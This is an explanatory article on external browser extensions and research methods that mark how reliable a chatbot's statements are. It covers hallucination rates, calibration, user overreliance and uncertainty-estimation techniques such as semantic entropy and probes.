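# External tools that annotate the reliability of AI answers: how they work and whether they help users

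## What is an external confidence annotator, and why would a user want one?

The prose of an AI chatbot's answer doesn't show which statements are reliable and which are doubtful. A confidence annotator is software that marks an answer, or parts of it, to show how likely it is to be right. The mark may be a percentage, a colour, a warning icon or a note on whether a cited source supports the sentence. The annotator is external if someone other than the chatbot's developer makes and runs it. Examples include browser extensions, uncertainty highlighters and citation checkers (tools that test whether a cited source exists and supports the statement attached to it).

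Suppose a saver in Britain asks a chatbot how Individual Savings Accounts, or ISAs, work. These are accounts whose interest and gains escape tax. The answering model, meaning the AI system whose answer the tool checks, replies with five statements in one smooth paragraph. An annotator would split the reply into spans, stretches of text such as a name, a figure or a sentence, and lay a mark over each. With invented marks, the result might look like this:

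| Statement in the answer | Mark | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on savings in an ISA is free of UK income tax. | 97% | Yes |
| You can pay in up to £25,000 this tax year. | 35%, flagged | No: the limit is £20,000 |
| The tax year ends on 5 April. | 98% | Yes |
| You cannot carry unused allowance over to next year. | 93% | Yes |
| The government adds a 25% bonus to a Lifetime ISA, up to £1,000 a year. | 55%, flagged | Yes |

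The saver never sees the last column. Without the marks, all five sentences of the answer sound equally confident. The marks give the saver two statements to look up, one of which turns out to be true. The tool's detection rate, the share of false statements it flags, is one out of one. Its false alarm rate, the share of true statements it flags, is one out of four. Neither rate means much alone, because a tool can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging everything.

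The example is close to a real one. For its comparison *Can you trust AI*, the British consumer organisation Which? tested ChatGPT with a question that contained a wrong ISA allowance, and ChatGPT answered confidently without pointing out the error.

### Why a fluent sentence carries no sign of its reliability

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. To write an answer, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

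After the words "You can pay in up to £", the token "20" might have a probability of 0.6 and "25" a probability of 0.2. If the model picks "25", the sentence reads just as smoothly, and the reader sees £25,000 but not the token's probability. Even if shown, the probability would be a rough guide, because it measures how expected a wording is, and a popular mistake can be highly expected. Developers train models further to make answers helpful and polite, and many chatbots now search the web before they write. These steps can make errors rarer, but the same process still produces both correct and incorrect sentences. A false or unsupported statement that an AI presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

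Readers tend to trust polished answers, even when they are wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews experiments in which people rated fluent, well-structured answers as more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate, and trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated. The researchers also surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 68% had encountered hallucinations, and more than half of that group said they had noticed the error because the content was poor. People therefore catch the obvious errors, which may be the less dangerous ones. Forum AI, a firm that evaluates chatbots, found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to hide factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots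 struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Users also can't judge how reliable an answer is by how hard the question seems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the same system may answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture.

### Calibration and reliance

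Calibration is the match between a tool's stated confidence and how often the claims it marks are right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 claims it marks 80% are true. Calibration is a property of a whole batch of marks, so it can't be judged from a single one. A calibrated tool can also be unhelpful. Four of the five ISA statements are true, so a tool that marked all five 80% would be perfectly calibrated on that answer but wouldn't help the saver decide which figure to look up.

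The other basic terms describe what the user does. Overreliance means following an AI's answer when it is wrong, as when the saver pays in £25,000. Underreliance means rejecting an answer that is right and would have helped, as when the saver, after one bad answer, ignores the sound advice on the Lifetime ISA and loses the bonus. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, so the saver acts on the four true statements and looks up the allowance.

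Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to overlook what the aid fails to flag. A saver who never thinks to check the £25,000 because it carries no warning is showing the second tendency. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British research body, attributes the bias to people missing the cues that signal an error or rating the machine's judgement above their own. An annotator is also an automated aid, so users can over-rely on its marks as easily as on the chatbot's prose.

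Ryser and colleagues use the parallel terms overtrust, undertrust and calibrated trust. Trust is an attitude, which makes it different from the act of relying on an answer. The difference matters when reading experiments, because someone short of time may distrust a chatbot and use its answer anyway.

### Who can check an answer

The developer is best placed in most respects, because it can test a model before release, look inside it and retrain it. The business that deploys the model, say a bank with a chatbot on its help page, knows its own rules and can check the chatbot's answers against them. But it often rents the model and can see little of how it works.

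Many outside organizations now evaluate AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, based its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on two years of testing in areas critical to national security and public safety. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six leading models on voting questions, using 15 ordinary and five adversarial prompts per US state, and compared answers in English and Spanish. The Open Data Institute built a benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, from questions people ask about public services, and found that every model it tested gave answers of widely varying quality.

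Work of this kind evaluates a model over a sample of questions, which helps people choose a chatbot but does little to help them judge a particular answer. A model that gets 95% of a benchmark right may still have written the £25,000. Only the user will see that sentence, and users often ask because they don't know the subject.

External annotators are meant to address that gap. The tools of most interest here are both user-side and external. A user-side tool works where a person reads the answer, and that person chooses whether to use it. An external tool comes from someone independent of the chatbot's developer. A developer could offer a browser extension for checking its own chatbot, which would be user-side but not external. A bank could also buy a checker from an independent firm and run it on the bank's servers, where customers never see it. That checker would be external but not user-side.

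Chatbots also have built-in checks, such as a list of sources under the answer or, less often, a display of confidence. These may look just like an annotator's marks, but the developer decides what they show, how cautious they are and whether to keep them. A source list also comes from the same system whose reliability is in doubt. When Full Fact, Britain's independent fact-checking charity, asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of this. But it then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

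An annotator is external if an outside party owns it, but that doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the AI it checks. An outside firm may build its annotator on the same language model that wrote the answer, so both can make the same mistake.

### The case for an outsider, and the outsider's handicap

The argument for outside checking starts with developers' incentives. A developer that prints a confidence score of 35% next to its own sentences makes its product look worse than a rival's that prints nothing. Declining to answer has the same drawback. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tests the leading chatbots with false claims from the news. The technology site The Decoder reported that the share of these prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025. Over the same year, the rate at which they repeated false claims doubled, according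 to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

This does not show bad faith. Axios adds that the changes behind the shift, web access and fewer refusals, also made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts, and NewsGuard deliberately tests topics that attract falsehood. Developers also lose customers when their products embarrass people. Still, the companies chose to have their chatbots answer rather than admit ignorance. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* calls for public trust to rest on evidence rather than marketing claims. The makers of annotators also have an incentive to flag too much, because a checker that rarely flags anything seems to do little.

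An external annotator, however, has less information than the chatbot's developer. The developer can see the token probabilities, the documents the chatbot retrieved, its hidden instructions and the exact version that wrote the answer. A browser extension generally has only the text on the page and whatever it can find elsewhere. The head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. Those auditors would have access to the companies' systems, whereas an external annotator is also independent but lacks that access.

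From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put neutrally worded questions about claims they were checking to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, and in five months they recorded 39 major errors. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its own retest on the Gemini website had consistently debunked the same claims. The retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Full Fact's debunkings were online by then and chatbots had already begun to cite them. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a programming interface and so had not tested the ordinary consumer product. That objection has force, because Full Fact concedes that it cannot tell which version people get in an app. An annotator at least avoids this problem, because it reads the answer the user received.

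### How often answers fail, and how often people check

The best models make fewer errors than they used to, but they still make some. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the leading model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Models do worse on contested subjects. In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

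The evidence closest to an annotator's task comes from the 2026 benchmark report Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For ten weeks the charity asked leading models the same questions every day. Its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand, from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored five things:

- factuality, including whether the answer avoids hallucination
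- transparency, which covers admitting uncertainty and citing good sources
- timeliness
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, meaning balance on democratically important questions

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one UK nation as if they applied in all four. They were uneven in attributing claims to sources, and in a handful of cases they failed outright on consistency. Someone who asks only on the Sunday cannot tell that Monday's answer would differ.

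Full Fact's earlier trial shows why marks on single statements could help. When asked whether the British prime minister had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, Grok correctly said no but attributed to Mamdani a remark about the UK that he had not made. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the invented remark but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. A single score for either answer would have covered both a true statement and a false one without showing which was which. The 39 errors can't be used to estimate how often everyday answers fail, because they are a count rather than a rate and the questions concerned claims already under suspicion.

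Discussions of whether people check AI output themselves mostly cite some version of one claim, that 66% of employees use it without checking its accuracy. The University of Melbourne's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* says that many rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy, and gives 66% in brackets. Ryser and colleagues repeat the number as the share of employees who rely on language models' output without verifying it.

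The 66% figure comes from a survey reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which the University of Melbourne carried out with the accounting firm KPMG. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Among those who used AI at work, about 34% said they had never "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often. The 66% combines the last two groups, so it counts everyone who has ever skipped the check, including people who almost always make it.

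Answers to another question in the same survey contradict the popular reading. When asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% said most of the time or always. The other 44% verify it only sometimes, rarely or never, which is close to the 42% above. It would be fairer to say that, of employees who use AI at work, about four in ten regularly use its output without checking it. That is still serious, since 56% admitted to having made at least one mistake in their work because of AI.

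The corrected figure is two years old, covers all AI tools rather than only chatbots, and depends on people reporting their own lapses, which Gillespie and colleagues suspect they understate. It also varies widely between countries. The share who had ever relied on AI output without evaluating it was 78% in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) and 51% in the matching *New Zealand snapshot* (2025). Across the whole sample, employees who trusted AI more at work engaged with it less critically, other things being equal. The people who would benefit most from a warning may therefore be the least inclined to install a tool that provides one.

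## What tools exist, and what do they look at?

Most of the confidence annotators that anyone can install are small browser extensions. Their marks look similar but are based on very different evidence. Some extensions scan the wording of an answer, some colour labels that the answering model wrote about its own claims, some ask a second AI, and some look for the answer's statements in outside sources.

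Suppose a chatbot writes "The treaty was definitely signed in 1951", and the true year is 1952. Whether a tool flags the sentence depends on what it examines:

| Kind of tool | What it examines | It flags the sentence if | It misses the error if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern scanner | The wording of the answer | "definitely" is on its list of suspect words | the chatbot leaves out "definitely" |
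| Colouring tool | Tags the answering model gives its own claims | the model tags the date as doubtful | the model tags the date as well supported |
| Second-AI checker | Another model's verdict | the second model gives 1952 | the second model also gives 1951 |
| Source comparer | Reference works or web pages | it finds the right treaty and compares the years | it finds nothing, or matches the words and ignores the year |

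### Word-pattern scanners

*LLM BS Detector*, an extension for ChatGPT, Claude and three other chatbots, flags phrases in their answers. In the examples its maker publishes, it marks hedges such as "probably", "usually" and "I think" in yellow, and "definitely", "guaranteed" and "trust me" in red. It also marks "according to the docs" in red when no link follows.

The scanner would therefore give the treaty sentence a red flag. It would also flag "The treaty was definitely signed in 1952", which is true, but not "The treaty was signed in 1951", which is false, because it reacts to the adverb and doesn't check the year. Its maker warns on the store page that the tool "cannot tell you if a specific fact is wrong" and only flags wording that tends to go with unverified answers.

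That tendency is weak. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Two of the researchers sorted the answers by correctness and wording. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A tool that flagged exactly those hedges would have had a detection rate of about 25% and a false alarm rate of about 11%. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers contained assertive words such as "definitely", so a tool that flagged such words would have caught almost none of them.

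Hedges were somewhat informative, since answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time and answers without one 40%. But someone given one right and one wrong answer at random, and guessing from the wording which was which, would have been correct only about 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. These figures don't transfer exactly to the extension, because it flags "likely" and "generally", which Sadi and colleagues grouped with plain statements. The extension would therefore mark more answers, both right and wrong.

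Confident words can even be a good sign. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups claims that two models, Qwen and Llama, made from memory by the wording they used:

| Wording of the claim | Qwen: share correct | Llama: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

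Yellow flags on the hedges would have helped readers here, but a red flag on "certainly" would have marked the most reliable claims as doubtful. In 67% of its answers, Qwen used neither hedges nor words like "certainly", so a scanner that looks for such wording would find nothing to flag.

A word list also assumes that a phrase means the same thing everywhere. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this assumption on 13 models, including GPT-5, and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. The confidence behind a given hedge varied between tasks, and different hedges within a task often reflected nearly the same confidence. A model may therefore be about as confident when it writes "perhaps"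 as when it writes "probably".

Other scanners check for more patterns. HalluDetector, sold as *Hallucination detector for ChatGPT*, also looks for factual claims without a citation, specific dates, and numbers with three or more significant figures. Rules like these could flag 1951 or 1952 equally easily, regardless of which is correct. Since version 1.1, the extension also re-runs the query for suspicious answers and flags those that vary a lot, which estimates confidence statistically instead of testing wording. But if the word patterns decide which answers count as suspicious, the extension would never re-run the query for a plainly worded error.

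Everything Threads' *LiveScope* scores answers for flattery, hidden hedges and over-confident assertions. In Chrome and related browsers, a language model on the user's device does the scoring, so it may recognise over-confident wording that is not on a preset list. Everything Threads also promises that the tool catches "fabricated specifics", but mentions no outside source for checking details such as dates.

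The gap between what a tool is said to do and how it works matters more for *AI Seatbelt*, because PrivacyStudios sells it to lawyers and accountants for $19 a month. The extension applies 17 rules and, according to the company, flags fabricated case citations without any network calls. Software can recognise the form of a citation offline, but it would need a register of cases to check whether the case exists, and the extension's total size of 91 kilobytes leaves little room for one.

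### Colouring tools: the model marks its own work

Users of Kunkun's extension *AI Credibility Visualizer* copy a prompt into their chatbot's custom instructions. The prompt instructs the chatbot to attach a short code to every claim, showing what the claim is based on. The extension hides the codes and colours the paragraphs: green for strong sources and confirmed facts, orange for weak sources or possibly outdated memory, and red for speculation or time-sensitive claims made without a search.

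The extension was made by a third party, but it displays the answering model's own ratings. If the model tags the 1951 claim as well supported, the extension colours it green. A reader who sees only the colour could easily mistake it for an independent assessment.

Self-assessment can still be useful. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to give a confidence score with each answer to 99 trivia questions. Comparing the scores of one right and one wrong answer, chosen at random, would identify the wrong one about 95% of the time, far better than hedges did in the study by Sadi and colleagues. The figure is rough because each model made only eight or nine mistakes, but it suggests that asking a model for its confidence reveals more than scanning its prose.

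The confidence scores were less helpful for longer text, which is closer to what the extension colours. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about people's lives, each with a confidence score. Claims that Wikipedia supported averaged 0.92 and claims it contradicted averaged 0.83. Only five claims were contradicted, but a reader would probably find 0.83 reassuring. When the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the trivia answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 in either direction. Kunkun lets users choose between versions of the credibility prompt, so two people could see different colours on the same claim.

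Tags about sources can also be wrong because a model may cite a document it didn't use. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested models that answer from retrieved passages and cite them. The researchers replaced a fact in the passages with a false one and asked again, to see whether the answer followed the text or the model's memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In those cases the model cited a passage that agreed with what it would have written anyway. A tag that credits the passage is wrong about where the claim came from, even if the claim is true.

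### Asking a second AI

Aiconic's *pinock.io* sends an answer, or a paragraph of it, to the company's servers for what the maker calls "multi-model fact-checking". It highlights doubtful claims and statistics and checks links and citations. WebCore's *LLM Cross-Checker* combines several models' assessments into one verdict: high confidence, caution or high risk. Its maker advertises five other models, but the free plan includes two and the standard paid plan four. Some word-pattern scanners can also use a second AI. *LLM BS Detector* has a button that sends the message to a model of the user's choice. owenkleinmaier's *Glassbox* scans for hedges and weasel words in its free mode but uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model in its full mode.

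Unlike a word list, a second model may have learned that the year was 1952. It can flag a wrong year even when the first model states it plainly, and it can leave a true sentence unflagged even if it contains the word "definitely". It can also be wrong and flag a correct date.

The main doubt is whether the second model fails on different questions from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate. The second finding is a problem for a user who wants the best available checker for one of the best chatbots. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied 265,000 sampled answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found, in an exploratory comparison,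 that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would explain. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who looked the answer up separately, though disagreement between models is still a good reason to check the answer.

### Comparing the text with outside sources

EasyExplorar's *HalluCheck* extension compares a passage the user highlights in a chatbot's answer with sources such as Wikipedia, Wikidata (a database) and Crossref (a register of scholarly publications). Green stands for verified, yellow for uncertain and red for potential misinformation. EasyExplorar last updated the extension in April 2025. According to its maker, *Verol* automatically picks out the factual claims as the answer appears, looks for each in live sources, and shows a red or green mark with a confidence score, a quotation and a link.

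This approach is the most direct way to catch the wrong date, but several steps have to go right. The tool must identify which treaty the sentence means, perhaps from an earlier paragraph. It needs a correct source that covers the treaty. It must then compare the right date, because a treaty has separate dates for signature, ratification and entry into force. Software that crudely scores how similar two sentences are can fail at this last step, because it would rate "signed in 1951" and "signed in 1952" as almost identical and might count the page that disproves the claim as support for it. When a search finds nothing, the claim may be false, or it may just be obscure or recent.

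Many tools give the search results to a language model, which compares them with the claims. zsuryk's *delulu*, an experimental Firefox add-on, generates search queries, fetches results from the web and has an AI judge assess each claim against them. This combines two of the methods. The judge can still misinterpret a page, but it doesn't rely only on what it learned in training, and if the tool shows the passage it used, the user can read it too.

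### The missing accuracy tests

None of these extensions appears to have a published independent accuracy test, and the makers' store pages give no detection or false alarm rates. Low demand may partly explain this, since the highest user count on any of the pages is 26. The nearest independent comparison, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), covers tools that check scholarly references. On 104 references, 33 of them problematic, the tools differed in how many problems they caught and how often they flagged valid references.

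Without test results, users have only the makers' descriptions to rely on, and these can change quickly. In January 2026, kustyuka's page for *pinock.io* read "Install now and stop the lies." By September, Aiconic was describing the same product as "not a guarantee that an answer is correct" and warning that its checks could produce wrong findings.

### HILL, a research prototype from 2024

More is known about *HILL* (Hallucination Identifier for Large Language Models), an older tool that never became a commercial product. Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) built it as a web application that put a ChatGPT conversation next to a confidence score, highlighted errors, a list of sources, and ratings of commercial interest and political slant.

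The researchers first showed nine people three clickable mock-ups with different features. Six chose a fold-out list of source links as one of their favourite features, and seven saw no use in a general disclaimer that AI can be wrong. Participants liked the confidence scores but wanted to know how the software calculated them.

In the finished prototype, ChatGPT (then version 3.5) wrote the answer and also did most of the checking. HILL asked it for supporting web addresses and dropped the dead ones, which in early trials were about half. It then asked ChatGPT to rate the commercial interest and political slant of the answer, to list errors and subjective statements while acting "as an independent fact checker", and to grade the answer's accuracy from 0 to 100. The overall score was a weighted sum:

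- 50% from the accuracy grade
- 30% from the number of errors and subjective statements on the list
- 10% from the number of working links
- 5% each from commercial interest and political slant

At least 80% of the score came from ChatGPT's assessment of its own answer. A single working link earned half the points available for sources, even if the page didn't support the answer.

Leiser and colleagues tested HILL's error detection with 128 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short texts. Half of the questions had an answer in the text, and the rest did not, often because they rested on a false assumption.

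| | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| HILL flagged something | 24 | 28 |
| HILL flagged nothing | 14 | 62 |

The tool flagged 63% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. Flagged answers were wrong more often than the rest (46% compared with 18%). Many of the false alarms concerned statements that ChatGPT classified as subjective, often because they came without a reference. The confidence score was far less informative, averaging 83.8 for right answers and 82.4 for wrong ones. Even so, several of the five people the researchers later interviewed considered it the most important feature.

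In a separate survey, 17 people rated HILL's validity at 6.0 out of 7 and ChatGPT's at 4.8, although the same model wrote the answers in both. They also worried less about statements that HILL presented as facts. The researchers warn that this could increase overreliance when the tool misses an error, as it did with 14 of the 38 wrong answers. They did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and the five interviewees watched videos of HILL instead of using it. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, so the detection rate can't be carried over to a tool that runs on a current model. *PageGuide* (2026), a later research extension, instead highlights the passages on a web page that support an AI's answer about that page.

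## How can software estimate whether an AI's statement is reliable?

The makers of browser extensions have published no accuracy tests, but researchers have tested the underlying methods on many models. The methods differ mainly in what they need to see. For a closed model, which outsiders can use but not inspect, some of that material is out of reach:

| What the tool examines | Methods | Can a browser extension get it for a closed model in 2026? |
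|---|---|---|
| Only the text | Confidence stated by the model; a second AI as judge | Yes |
| Repeated answers to the same question | Semantic entropy and other agreement checks | Yes, by sending the question again several times |
| Token probabilities | Token uncertainty, perplexity | Not from the chat page, and only for some models through a programming interface |
| The model's internal activity | Probes | No, though the tool's maker could run a separate open model on the text |

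A chat page doesn't display token probabilities. An extension could request them through the developer's programming interface, using the user's own account key. But OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to drop these requests unless they turn off the model's reasoning. They can do that with the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude, but the interface ignores requests for token probabilities, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Even when an interface returns them, they apply to a newly written answer, not the one on the user's screen.

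### AUC, the usual measure of success

Most studies report a method's AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen false statement a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

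In the invented ISA example, the false statement had a mark of 35%, and the four true ones had 97%, 98%, 93% and 55%. The false statement ranks below the true one in all four pairs, so the AUC is 1. If the tool had given the true statement about the Lifetime ISA bonus a mark of 30%, the false statement would have ranked lower in only three of the four pairs, and the AUC would have been 0.75.

AUC depends only on the order of the marks, so dividing every mark by ten would leave it unchanged, even though a statement marked 90% would then be marked 9%. Many studies therefore also report a calibration error. They group statements by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of statements that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

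### Token probability

Programming interfaces usually return the natural logarithm of each token's probability. A tool can turn this into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(log probability)

A log probability of −1 corresponds to a probability of 0.37 and an uncertainty of 0.63. In the ISA example, the model gave the token "25" a probability of 0.2, which corresponds to a log probability of −1.61 and an uncertainty of 0.80.

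Multiplying token probabilities gives longer text a lower score. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. Software therefore often averages the log probabilities instead, and perplexity is a common score based on that average. Another common score, token entropy, measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens, whichever one the software picked.

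All these scores measure uncertainty about wording as well as about fact. For example, a model could correctly give the ISA limit as "£20,000", "20,000 pounds" or "a total of £20,000". If it splits its probability between them, each looks uncertain, even though all three mean the same thing. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, notes that the likelihood of a whole sequence doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

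*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score, because other words could easily have appeared in its place. The error is the year, since Curie won her physics prize in 1903.

Token scores work better on short answers, which leave less room for different wordings. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested token entropy on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Token entropy had an AUC of 0.84 on trivia answers but 0.71 on the names, dates and citations in long answers. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.60 on short spans within the answers of Qwen3-14B, another open model.

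### Confidence stated by the model

A tool can also instruct the model to add a number to its answer, such as "Confidence: 78%". This works with any chatbot and costs almost nothing. However, the model generates the number as text, just like the rest of the answer, and it may reflect a style of speaking the model learned in training.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on models that handle images as well as text, in which 80.7% of the usable confidence statements were the maximum possible, whether the answer was right or wrong. Users can't find the errors from a mark that is nearly always 100%.

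The reliability of long answers is also difficult to estimate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) covers five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 26 to 49 percentage points, compared with 15 to 22 points for a score based on whether the model's other answers supported each sentence.

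*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the most useful comparison for external tools. It tests 24 methods that need only text, using GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3. The accuracy of stated confidence varied widely with the model and the difficulty of the questions. On questions that require combining several facts, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was right 26% of the time and its confidence was off by 64 points, while GPT-5-mini was right 62% of the time and its confidence was off by 12 points. On easier questions about a given passage, GPT-5-mini's confidence was off by only one point.

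The way the software asks for a confidence estimate also affects its accuracy. One prompt tells the model to list several possible answers, add "none of the above", and divide 100% between them. For the treaty in the earlier example, the model might give 55% to 1951, 35% to 1952 and 10% to "none of the above", instead of answering "1951, 95%". Compared with asking for a single number, this raised the average AUC on open questions from 0.72 to 0.77 and cut the calibration error from 23 to 14 points. Wang and Zhang suggest that it helps because the model has to compare alternatives. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence.

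A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This requires access to token probabilities. The evidence for the method is mixed. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* ranks it as the strongest method for sentence-length answers, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues it was barely better than chance (AUC 0.53) because Qwen3-14B judged 93.8% of its own claims to be true.

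### Agreement across repeated answers

Asking the same question several times shows how stable the answer is. Semantic entropy measures that stability by meaning, so differences in wording don't count as doubt. It takes four steps:

1. The tool sends the question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens.
2. A smaller language model compares the answers in pairs. If each of two answers implies the other, they go into the same group.
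3. The tool works out each group's share, *p*. The original method adds up the probabilities of the answers in a group, but a tool that sees only text can count them.
4. It calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat.

Suppose that of ten answers about the treaty, seven give 1951, two give 1952 and one gives 1953. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats. If all ten answers gave different years, the entropy would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers.

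If all ten answers give 1951 but the true year is 1952, the entropy is still 0. The formula in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) would convert that entropy into full confidence. This is the main weakness of agreement checks. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that they may miss a hallucination that appears in every sample. A mistake that was common in the training text is likely to recur this way.

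Disagreement between answers can also make correct answers look unreliable. If the user asks for an example of a country that signed the treaty, ten different answers could all be right. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the weaknesses of consistency checks.

Semantic entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, not for the displayed answer. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, it is 0.80 whether the user sees the most common answer or the one that appeared only once. An annotator would do better to report how many fresh answers agree with the displayed one, which would be seven out of ten for 1951 and one out of ten for 1953.

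Some methods compare the displayed answer with other sampled answers to the same question. In Wang and Zhang's tests, which used five samples per question, the best known of these methods, SelfCheckGPT, reached an average AUC of 0.78 on open questions, compared with 0.76 for semantic entropy. Methods that checked whether answers supported or contradicted each other generally did better than methods that measured how similar they sounded, probably because two answers can sound alike and still give different dates.

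An extension can use any of these methods with a closed model, but Zhang and colleagues put the cost at 10 to 20 times that of a single answer. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. OpenAI doesn't let programmers adjust the randomness when a model's reasoning is on, so a tool is limited to the variation that the default setting produces.

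### Probes on internal activity

As a language model processes each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is writing something false. It can score each token as it appears, without sampling additional answers or searching for evidence.

Obeso and colleagues built their probes in four steps:

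1. They had open models write long answers to thousands of prompts about specialist topics, famous people, court cases and scholarly references.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the names, organisations, places, dates and citations. It labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
3. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the hidden states of a layer near the end of the model. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
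4. They gave each name or date the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may sit in only one of them. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

The labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers inserted errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

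The probes still did far better than a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | AUC | Detection rate at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
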